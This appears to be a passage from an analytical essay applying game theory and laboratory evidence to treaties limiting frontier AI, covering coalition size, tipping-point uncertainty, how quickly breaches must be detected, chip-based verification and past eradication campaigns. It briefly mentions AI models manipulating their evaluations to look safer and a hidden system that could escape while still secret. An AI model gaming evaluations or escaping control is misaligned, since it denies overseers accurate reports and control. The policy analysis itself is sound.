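The length of a treaty can also discourage leaving. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, countries reduce emissions partly by investing in clean technology, but the treaty covers only emissions. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it for deeper cuts in the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest little when a negotiation is near. If all the expected members sign up, they agree on a long treaty and invest properly. If one stays out, the others may prefer a short treaty, hoping that country will soon return. Investment is then low, which hurts everyone, including the country that stayed out.

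That threat can support a large coalition only under certain conditions. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members when the cost of clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, but only up to four when it rises twice as steeply.

Karp and Simon traced the limit of three to the basic model's assumption that the cost of each additional unit of effort rises steadily. They proved that the limit holds whenever this cost rises at a constant or increasing rate and the benefits of effort are proportional to total effort. If the cost rises more and more slowly, perhaps because another technology takes over at high levels of effort, a stable coalition can be any size. A state that joins has to raise its effort to the level of the existing members, and this added effort costs it more than it gains from it. In return,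 all the members increase their effort because the coalition now has one more member to benefit. When additional effort doesn't become much more expensive, this increase is large enough to make joining worthwhile.

States could also form several small coalitions. Harstad cites work by Asheim and colleagues in which two agreements leave countries better off than a single global treaty. In the ten-state example, three coalitions of three would each be stable. Each member would earn 23.5 and the one remaining state 27.5, compared with 11.5 for members and 15.5 for outsiders with a single coalition. This is an improvement for emissions, but if any one state can cause the danger, the tenth state still could, because it would be outside every agreement.

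### When the smallest effort decides

In the models above, a state that leaves the treaty can still benefit from what the others do. With a pure weakest-link good, a state that leaves loses protection along with everyone else.

*Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) applies the two stability tests to weakest-link goods. When the states are identical, every coalition is stable, but none improves on what the states would do without a treaty. This result assumes that states acting separately will settle on the best of their many equilibria. But in the minimum-effort experiments, large groups usually ended up at the worst one. A treaty for a weakest-link good therefore has to give each state confidence that all the others will act.

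A minimum-participation clause, which delays a treaty's obligations until enough states have ratified it, can lead many countries to join without being forced. Suppose the first section's weakest-link example had ten states instead of three. Without a treaty, a state that makes the full effort earns 10 if the other nine do the same and loses 10 if any of them doesn't, so it needs about 93% confidence in each of the nine to take the risk. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten have ratified, a state that ratifies earns 10 if the others do too and 0 if they don't. A state that refuses gets 0 either way. Ratifying can't leave a state worse off, so it no longer has to trust the others to go along. Once the treaty is in force, no state gains by dropping out.

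The nearest laboratory evidence comes from *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025). Players could set up an institution that formed and made decisions only by unanimity. In theory, every group should have reached the best outcome. Players did form the institutions and contributions rose, but they stayed below the best level. The researchers could explain the results only with a model in which people make mistakes. Mistakes matter under unanimity because a single confused or stubborn player can block the agreement.

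A clause that requires every state to join is less believable for a summation good than for a weakest-link good. In the earlier ten-state example, each state would compare 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, and sign if it believed the clause. But if one state refuses, the other nine earn 9.5 each by abandoning the treaty and 41.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. They have good reason to go ahead, and the state that refused then earns 81.5. A government that foresees this will not take the clause seriously. With a weakest-link good, the nine gain nothing by going ahead without the tenth, so their threat to abandon the treaty is believable.

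The favorable result for weakest-link problems depends on states wanting similar things. Caparrós and Finus found that when states differ, a coalition that raises the common level is never stable without payments between members. In the first section's example of three unequal states, the third would refuse to join a treaty that raised the level from 1 to 4. A clause requiring all three to join wouldn't help, because the third could still block the treaty by refusing. Caparrós and Finus also proved that, with payments, there is always at least one stable coalition that improves on no cooperation.

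The clause that sets when a treaty takes effect also has to specify which states count. If a limit on frontier AI took effect after any 50 ratifications, it could bind 50 countries with no advanced AI industry and leave out the two that mattered. If it required ratification by every state close to the frontier, members would know that the most dangerous competitors were bound, but any one of those states could hold up the treaty. All of them would also remain free to race until the last ratification, and when capabilities are advancing quickly, the danger may arrive before the treaty takes effect.

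### Why mutual restraint lies between the two cases

A limit on frontier AI may be as fragile as a weakest-link good, since a single defector could undo it, and as tempting to defect from as an agreement to cut emissions. How easily states will join depends on whether the fragility or the temptation is stronger.

The earlier example of a limit with a tipping point had ten states, and each defector added a 10% chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 100. When defecting brought a gain of 5, the game was a stag hunt, and in that case even a small treaty could be enough. If three states commit firmly to the limit, only seven others might defect, which is too few to make defection worthwhile, so all ten end up restrained. A treaty that took effect after three ratifications would therefore work as well as one that required ten.

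If the gain from defecting rises to 20, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Without a treaty, all ten states defect, the chance of disaster is 65%, and each state expects a net loss of about 45. If treaty members can hold each other to their promises, a coalition of five reduces the chance of disaster to 41%, so each member expects to lose 41. The five stay together because if one left, the other four would no longer find restraint worthwhile, and all ten states would be back at 45. A sixth state has no reason to join, because it would expect to lose 34 as a member but only 21 outside.

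A clause requiring all ten states to join wouldn't solve this. If one refused, the other nine would expect to lose 10 each if they restrained themselves anyway and 45 each if they gave up. They would therefore go ahead without it, and the state that refused would come out 10 ahead. This is the same free-riding problem that arises with emissions.

The result changes again if a single defector is almost certain to cause a disaster. At a 95% risk per defector, a state that stays out gains 20 but expects to lose 95. Once one state had refused, the other nine would also have no reason to hold back, so a clause requiring all ten to sign becomes believable. The grimmest view of AI risk, that anyone's superintelligence would kill everyone, therefore implies that states should be quite easy to persuade to sign, but only if they hold that view themselves and believe that the others do too.

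### A danger line that everyone can see

Some dangers begin suddenly when a threshold is crossed. Barrett has argued that if everyone knows where the threshold is, fear of crossing it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game and so make a treaty self-enforcing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this argument in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for money.

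Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but neither statement was binding.

When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the others to buy exactly their share had no reason to buy less, because buying one chip fewer would save at most €1 and cost the student €15. Everyone buying nothing was also an equilibrium, but the students could easily agree on 15 each.

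In other groups, the number of chips needed was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and was determined at the end by spinning a wheel. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the usual benefit. The group as a whole gained €2, more than the €1 price of an expensive chip, but no student had a selfish reason to pay €1 for a personal gain of €0.20.

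The results followed the theory closely. Eight of the ten groups that knew both the line and the size of the loss avoided the loss. All ten groups that knew the line, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, avoided it too. None of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain line did. Groups that knew the line bought about 153 chips on average, while the others bought fewer than 80. In both groups that knew the line and still failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

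Among students who knew the line, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had promised, while about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer. Groups that were uncertain of the line had proposed higher targets than the others, partly to encourage each other to give more.

The students needed to know quite precisely where the line was. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range of possible lines is narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which here is €15 divided by €0.95, or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of that value, with ten groups for each, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

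| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicted. The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss.

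Uncertainty about the line may do even more harm when the danger depends on the least careful participant. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared the sum and minimum rules and found this uncertainty especially damaging under the minimum rule, where nobody can make up for one low contribution. According to an earlier version of the paper, *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty didn't affect contributions under the sum rule. That differs from the Magdeburg results, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the design of the game. Non-binding pledges made success more likely under both rules, and more so under the minimum rule.

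### The unknown line for AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous to everyone, or whether there is a single such level, and experts disagree about the odds. Experiments in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* suggest that this is the worst situation for cooperation. Players did worse when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, and worst when they also didn't know how likely each possible threshold was.

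The same logic applies when the danger comes from one leading state. Suppose the leader gains 2 from each extra point of capability, and that it and nine other states would each lose 100 in a disaster. If everyone knows that the danger begins at 95, the leader stops just below it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, each extra point in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. This raises the leader's expected loss by only 1, so it keeps going, although the ten states' combined expected loss rises by 10. If researchers could narrow the range to ten points, each extra point would raise the leader's expected loss by 10, and it would stop before reaching the range. In this example, the leader starts to hold back once the range is narrower than 50 points.

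Better measurement of dangerous capabilities could therefore help a treaty more than another general warning of a terrible outcome. In the Magdeburg experiment, students cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Governments may likewise be able to agree on a limit even if they disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they all think it would be bad enough and know where it begins.

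An uncertain threshold is still better than none. Students who faced one bought many chips, even though the theory predicted they would buy none. Many of those chips were the cheap ones, however, and states might likewise adopt cheap precautions against an uncertain AI danger but still refuse expensive ones.

### Can agreed warning signs stand in for the line?

If nobody can locate the danger in advance, governments might agree to act when they see it coming. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a treaty of this kind. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. She argues that the US and China should negotiate when to brake, since a permanent speed limit is unrealistic. Her possible indicators include:

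- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

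Two experiments suggest how well warnings might work. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put people in groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players could put money into a shared fund, and if the fund ended up too small, they lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the fund needed $120, while the rest knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact target received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

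| What the groups knew | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% |

The vague warning made little difference. The precise warning raised contributions significantly. The success rate also rose from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each condition, that increase was not statistically significant. Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

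The second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, involved 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, Hurlstone, White and Newell warned some groups that the danger was closer than they had thought, so they would need to contribute about 150 of their 200 tokens instead of about 100. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the beginning also succeeded 28% of the time. Hurlstone and colleagues concluded that warnings can support measures such as rewards and punishments but can't replace them.

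Players' pledges after the warning generally predicted what they contributed, but their pledges at the start did not. An AI treaty could therefore require each government to make a new public commitment whenever an indicator is triggered.

Wagman's proposal has an advantage over the warnings in these experiments because governments would agree on their response beforehand. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that warnings of a climate tipping point may not appear, may be false alarms, or may come too late for anything except emergency measures. A prepared response could save months of negotiation. Two governments could also agree on an exact indicator, such as AI systems passing a certain test or a company using a certain amount of computing power, even if they didn't know how close they were to a catastrophe. In a stag hunt, that could be enough, because each would know when the other was supposed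 to stop.

But an agreed line doesn't deter states in the way a natural one does. Students in Magdeburg who crossed the known line automatically lost €15. A state that passes an agreed indicator may suffer nothing, and if the real danger still seems some way off, it has the same reason to continue as before. A state tempted in this way will stop at the line only if the other parties notice and respond to violations. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that states are better off complying.

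The indicators may also be unreliable. If models are learning to manipulate their evaluations, which is one of Wagman's warning signs, their results on tests of biological or cyber capability may make them look safer than they are. Governments could allow for this by setting the agreed line well below the level that worries them, but they would then have to give up more of AI's benefits. In the second experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, all the groups that knew they needed 100 tokens reached that total, but only 64% of those that knew they needed 150 did.

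## How quickly must a breach be noticed?

States that have agreed to limit frontier AI must decide month after month whether to comply, and each can respond to what the others did earlier. Economists call this a repeated game. Cooperation can last in such a game even if every round is a prisoner's dilemma, provided the players care enough about the future and learn of a breach soon enough.

### Threatening to race

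Under a trigger strategy, a state keeps to the limit until it discovers that another state has breached it, and then abandons the limit too. In the harshest version, called a grim trigger, it never returns to the limit.

Suppose two states each earn 3 a month while both hold back. A state that cheats unnoticed earns 5 a month. Once its rival finds out, both race and earn 1 a month from then on. Each state values each month's payoff at 0.9 times the previous month's, so permanent restraint is worth 30. A state that cheats for k months before its rival notices earns a discounted total of 50 − 40 × 0.9^k, which is less than 30 if k is 6 or less.

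| Months before the rival notices | Cheater's total | Total from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 30 |

The rival must therefore notice within six months. If the states were more patient and gave each month 0.95 times the weight of the one before, they could allow 13 months, but at 0.8 they could allow only three. A government that expects someone to win the AI contest soon gives later months little weight, so it is harder to deter.

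Detection can deter cheating without following a timetable. If the rival has the same chance of discovering the breach every month, a chance of about 11% is enough, even though a cheater would then go undetected for nine months on average. Most of the deterrence comes from the possibility of early discovery, because the early months matter most.

### A lead that outlasts discovery

In this example, the two states are equals again once the race begins. Suppose instead that each month of secret work adds 0.25 to what the cheater earns in every month of the race that follows. The deadline for noticing then falls from six months to three. If a head start leaves the cheater earning 3 or more a month even in an open race, discovery does it no harm and the threat does not deter it. If four months of secret work are enough to win outright, a rival that starts racing in the fifth month is too late.

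*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out such a deadline for an imaginary pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The numbers are illustrative, and some come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the follower secretly broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the follower would catch up faster if it started later. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would catch a first-day breach in time but not one that began a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

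Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheater. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. As the time available to discover a breach shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost.

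Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in the same scenario, the leader would restart after a 36-month pause and still reach the most advanced systems first, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a breach.

### When punishers would rather forgive

The threat of an endless race is also weak because both states would gain by agreeing to drop it. In the first example, after the breach is discovered, each would earn 3 a month by returning to restraint and only 1 by racing. But a state that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply in the first place. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the states that are supposed to punish a breach never do better by forgiving it.

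One way to achieve this is to make the cheater do penance. For a fixed period, the cheater goes back to the limit while the other state is free to race, and then both hold back again. Suppose a state earns 0 a month when it alone holds back. The other state earns 5 a month during the penance instead of 3, so it has no reason to end the penance early. The cheater accepts because refusing would only postpone the penance. If the penance lasts ten months, the other state still has six months to notice a breach, as under the grim trigger.

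With frontier AI, the wronged state would punish the cheater by doing what the limit was meant to prevent. If racing alone is dangerous enough, the freedom to race may be worth less than 3 a month, and the state will prefer to forgive. In an extreme case in Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader then does better to stay paused than to retaliate against a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. The threat to retaliate becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

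### How many states can punish a cheater?

In larger groups, punishers usually have more to lose. Barrett found in a 1994 model of repeated dealings that treaties among many countries add little, and that model already required agreements to be renegotiation-proof.

Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) proved a conjecture by the economist Mancur Olson that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, the limit ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

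The earlier example of a fixed job, which costs a state c and is worth 1 to every state, shows why the number of states that can sustain cooperation can vary so much. If all N states do their jobs, each earns N − c. Suppose one cheats and must then do its job alone while the others stop. Each punisher earns 1 from the cheater's work. The punishers will go through with this only if full cooperation would earn them no more than 1, so N can be at most c + 1. For patient states, the limit is two at a cost of 1.5 and nine at 8.5, matching the earlier coalition sizes, and 200 at 199.5. In each case, full cooperation earns a state only 0.5. Barrett likewise found that about 200 countries could sustain cooperation only when the gains from it were small.

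A larger group could appoint a few punishers and have everyone else keep working. With 20 states and a cost of 8.5, eight punishers would earn 12 each, slightly more than the 11.5 they would earn under full cooperation. But the 11 bystanders would earn only 3.5 each and would press the punishers to forgive the defector.

The laboratory evidence for Barrett's theory is weak. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) reports an experiment designed to match the theory's assumptions as closely as possible. The experiment tested two predictions and found very limited support for them. One was that the number of cooperating parties doesn't depend on the size of the group.

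Barrett also found that it makes no difference whether states keep their treaties out of respect for international law or because the treaties punish violations. In either case, the limit on cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free-riders. A government that would never violate a treaty can still refuse to join one, and detecting violations faster does not prevent that.

### Keeping pace with safety research

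Punishment may be unnecessary if the danger itself makes racing unattractive to states. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when this is true. Their model has two firms, but they think it might also apply to competition between the US and China.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability A is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold X, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The distance that matters is

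D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

Neither firm faces any risk while D is zero or less. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that may grow with D. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), so its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g, and a firm that is ahead usually waits for the other to catch up, unless safety is too far behind. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the threshold the same value as it actually has. With their values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, there are three regimes.

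| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Even a race between both firms pays more than pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Each firm does best to match the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.

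In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range, and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Two level firms that paced forever would earn 0.4 each, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

These are high hazards. If a firm at full speed takes a year to gain one unit of capability, a constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance. The cutoffs are high partly because each unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by more than seven. They would be lower if capability were less profitable or safety research moved faster. At g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms also care only about their own profits. A government would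 presumably count its citizens' lives as well, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after a breach. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing. As before, the firms would be tempted to forgive a breach instead of carrying out the threat. The simpler pacing strategy partly avoids this problem, because a firm that has moved slightly ahead can wait for its rival to catch up, and then both continue at the safe speed.

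### How long can a firm hide its progress?

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

- **Low risk:** below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
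- **Intermediate risk:** pacing is possible up to some maximum lag.
- **High risk:** pacing is possible at any lag, because racing doesn't pay even if nobody ever notices.

The following table shows the maximum lag that the formula gives with a constant hazard, their discount rate of 3 and the values above. It again assumes that a firm at full speed takes a year to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
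|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a discount rate of 3, the firms are very impatient and value a profit one year away at only 5% of the same profit today. At half that rate, the maximum lag for a hazard of 0.9 would be about 17 months. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

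Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an outside evaluator follow their internal work, as Amodei has proposed. If anything, the case for doing so is stronger than their model implies, because they assume that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. A real one could escape or speed up the next round of research while still secret.

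Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a random delay. In a numerical example, an endless race can sustain itself if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. The results change when each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. Two rational firms can then still stop together when news is slow. But if the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again when the delay falls below about 0.6.

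### From two firms to many states

Some of this reasoning carries over to larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh note in "Racing to Ruin" that when every firm immediately sees what the others do, their upper limit on how far a race goes holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows all the others will see it. They prove their results on delayed information only for two firms.

A rough extension of the formulas in "Cooperating Against Catastrophe" suggests that extra rivals would make an agreement more valuable without making a race less likely. Suppose a third firm reduced the others' profits as much as the second does. With α = 2 and β = 1, a race among all three would no longer increase anyone's profit, so the lower cutoff would fall to zero and pacing could be an equilibrium at any positive hazard. The upper cutoff would stay at 1, so at any hazard below 1, a firm that expected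 the others to race would still race.

Two-player models also leave out the difficulty of punishing only the cheater. With two players, the victim knows who committed the breach, and its response falls on the cheater. If one of 50 states cheats, the other 49 can't race against it without also racing against each other. Under a trigger strategy, false alarms can also start a race. If each state has a 1% chance every month of being wrongly accused, and one accusation starts a race, an agreement has a 79% chance of surviving a year with two states and a 30% chance with ten.

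### Two blocs and the odds of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat the same problem as a question of who would win a race. They propose building a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips that could prove to other countries how the chips' owners have used them. To judge whether an agreement based on such chips would last, they model two blocs that can each comply or secretly cheat. Once one bloc discovers cheating, both race.

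Compliance by both is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first cheater's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − p)w < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider U = 1.5 a reasonable value for winning and p = 10% a reasonable risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50% because the other bloc can start racing almost immediately. If winning is worth 2, however, the threshold drops to 56%, which leaves little room for a head start. At that value, a catastrophe risk of about a third would raise the threshold back to about 75%.

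Above some level of risk, even a bloc that is certain to win does not benefit from cheating. Aarne and Petrie put this level at 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. At U = 1.5 the correct figure is 33%, not 67%, so their case for stability is stronger than they state. However, they also treat defeat as no better than catastrophe, which may overstate stability because, as they acknowledge, a bloc that would rather lose to its rival than face disaster may be more willing to cheat.

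Aarne and Petrie expect chips that only report violations to be more stable than chips that block forbidden work, unless a cheater could win within hours, which they didn't consider plausible in April 2025. A bloc that secretly found a way around the blocking could pull ahead while its rival's chips still enforced the rules. If the chips only reported violations, the rival could respond at once.

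### How soon would anyone find a hidden training run?

There seems to be no published estimate, in months, of how long it would take to detect a large secret training run. Researchers have mostly asked how large a hidden site could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far. Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Concealing a site with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used to train AI, would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

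Electricity use is another clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. But naval reactors show that a state could generate this much power out of sight. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after three years the same computing capacity would need only about 32 megawatts. Spies or whistleblowers might still notice a site that satellites and power meters missed.

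Known data centres are easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments in equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. These inspectors would cover only the sites they knew about, so a determined cheater would build elsewhere.

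To turn this evidence into a deadline, we have to guess how well the search works. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret site. In Gan's scenario, their chance of finding it in time would be 72% at the start of the pause, 60% after one year and 45% after two, all above the 32% needed to deter a breach. In this section's first example, deterrence requires a monthly chance of about 11%, so the same investigators' 10% would be slightly too low.

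## What happened when one country held out in past global efforts?

No binding limit on frontier AI exists yet, so evidence of what a hold-out can do, and how other countries deal with it, has to come from older efforts. Smallpox, polio, ozone depletion and nuclear weapons each prompted a global effort that one country or a few could damage. All four efforts survived, so the sample is biased toward success. Barrett points out in *Global Disease Eradication* that earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed.

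### Smallpox

In Barrett's model, a country eliminates a disease once it has immunized a large enough share of its people to stop the disease spreading there. This threshold is 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. The disease disappears from the world only if every country reaches the threshold, so the outcome depends on the country with the lowest vaccination rate.

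The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was endemic in 31 countries and territories and killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), reports that by September 1973 smallpox remained endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The four Asian countries stopped transmission by the end of 1975, and Ethiopia did so in August 1976. By then, refugees and war had carried the disease from Ethiopia into Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977.

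Countries that still had smallpox harmed the rest in two ways. They reinfected neighbours that had eliminated the disease, as when returning refugees brought it back to Bangladesh in 1972. They also forced smallpox-free countries to keep paying for protection. In the late 1960s, the United States was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and related costs.

Most of the hold-outs were not free-riding. Barrett estimates in *Eradication versus control* that India gained about as much from smallpox eradication as the United States did, and that elimination cost India only about $17 million more than it was already spending. India had tried to eliminate the disease but failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skills.

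Ethiopia had less reason to care about smallpox. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that the country had a mild form of the disease and that famine was a much bigger problem. In Barrett's model, the last country becomes even more reluctant once its neighbours have eliminated the disease, because it is then less likely to import it.

WHO couldn't punish a government that did too little about smallpox, so its staff relied on persuasion, sometimes appealing directly to heads of state. Some governments also hid cases. Smallpox became endemic again in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971, but WHO wasn't certain of either until 1972. Independent commissions had to visit 63 countries and be satisfied that the disease was gone before other countries would stop vaccinating. Indonesia told its visitors that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries followed its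 example.

Foreign donors and WHO provided $98 million for smallpox eradication, and the endemic countries spent about $200 million. The disease had been costing the world about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at about 450 to 1 counting only the international money, and about 150 to 1 with the endemic countries' spending included. The United States would have gained about 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the whole international bill.

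Yet WHO members approved the first budget by only two votes, and cash donations came to less than $200,000 a year for the first seven years. Barrett (2007) writes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign "very nearly failed". He attributes this to the United States hoping others would share the cost, and to the benefits being spread so widely that nobody lobbied hard for them. The free riders were countries that could have paid to help the weak links, which were willing to accept that help.

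### Polio and the Kano boycott

When governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio, there were about 350,000 cases a year. By 2003 the disease was endemic in six countries, down from 125. That summer, three to five states in northern Nigeria (accounts differ) stopped vaccinating children. Kano held out longest, for about a year.

Local leaders claimed that the vaccine contained substances meant to sterilize Muslim girls. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) explains why people believed them. Many northerners distrusted the federal government, the invasion of Iraq had just begun, and several children in Kano had died in 1996 during a drug trial by the American company Pfizer. Kano's governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, argued that losing even ten children to polio was a lesser evil than leaving hundreds of thousands of girls infertile.

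Governor Shekarau would have had good reason to boycott the vaccine if the rumour had been true. The boycott therefore looks more like the unilateralist's curse, in which the player with the most mistaken estimate acts for everyone, than like free-riding. Politics also contributed to the boycott. Kaufmann and Feldbaum (2009), in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*, note that Shekarau belonged to the party of the president's defeated rival and stood to gain by making trouble for the federal government.

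Scientists could trace the spread of the virus by comparing the genes of samples. *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, found that 21 previously polio-free countries imported the virus between 2002 and 2005. In 18 of them, it came originally from Nigeria. It spread through Chad and Sudan to Saudi Arabia, and from there to Indonesia, which had 299 cases. Yemen had 478. Controlling the outbreaks cost more than $500 million. Nigeria's own cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006, two years after the boycott ended, because parents' trust was slow to return.

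The boycott was only partly to blame for these importations. The first came in September 2002, ten months before the boycott began, and in 2003 only 4% of children in northern Nigeria received a full course of routine vaccines.

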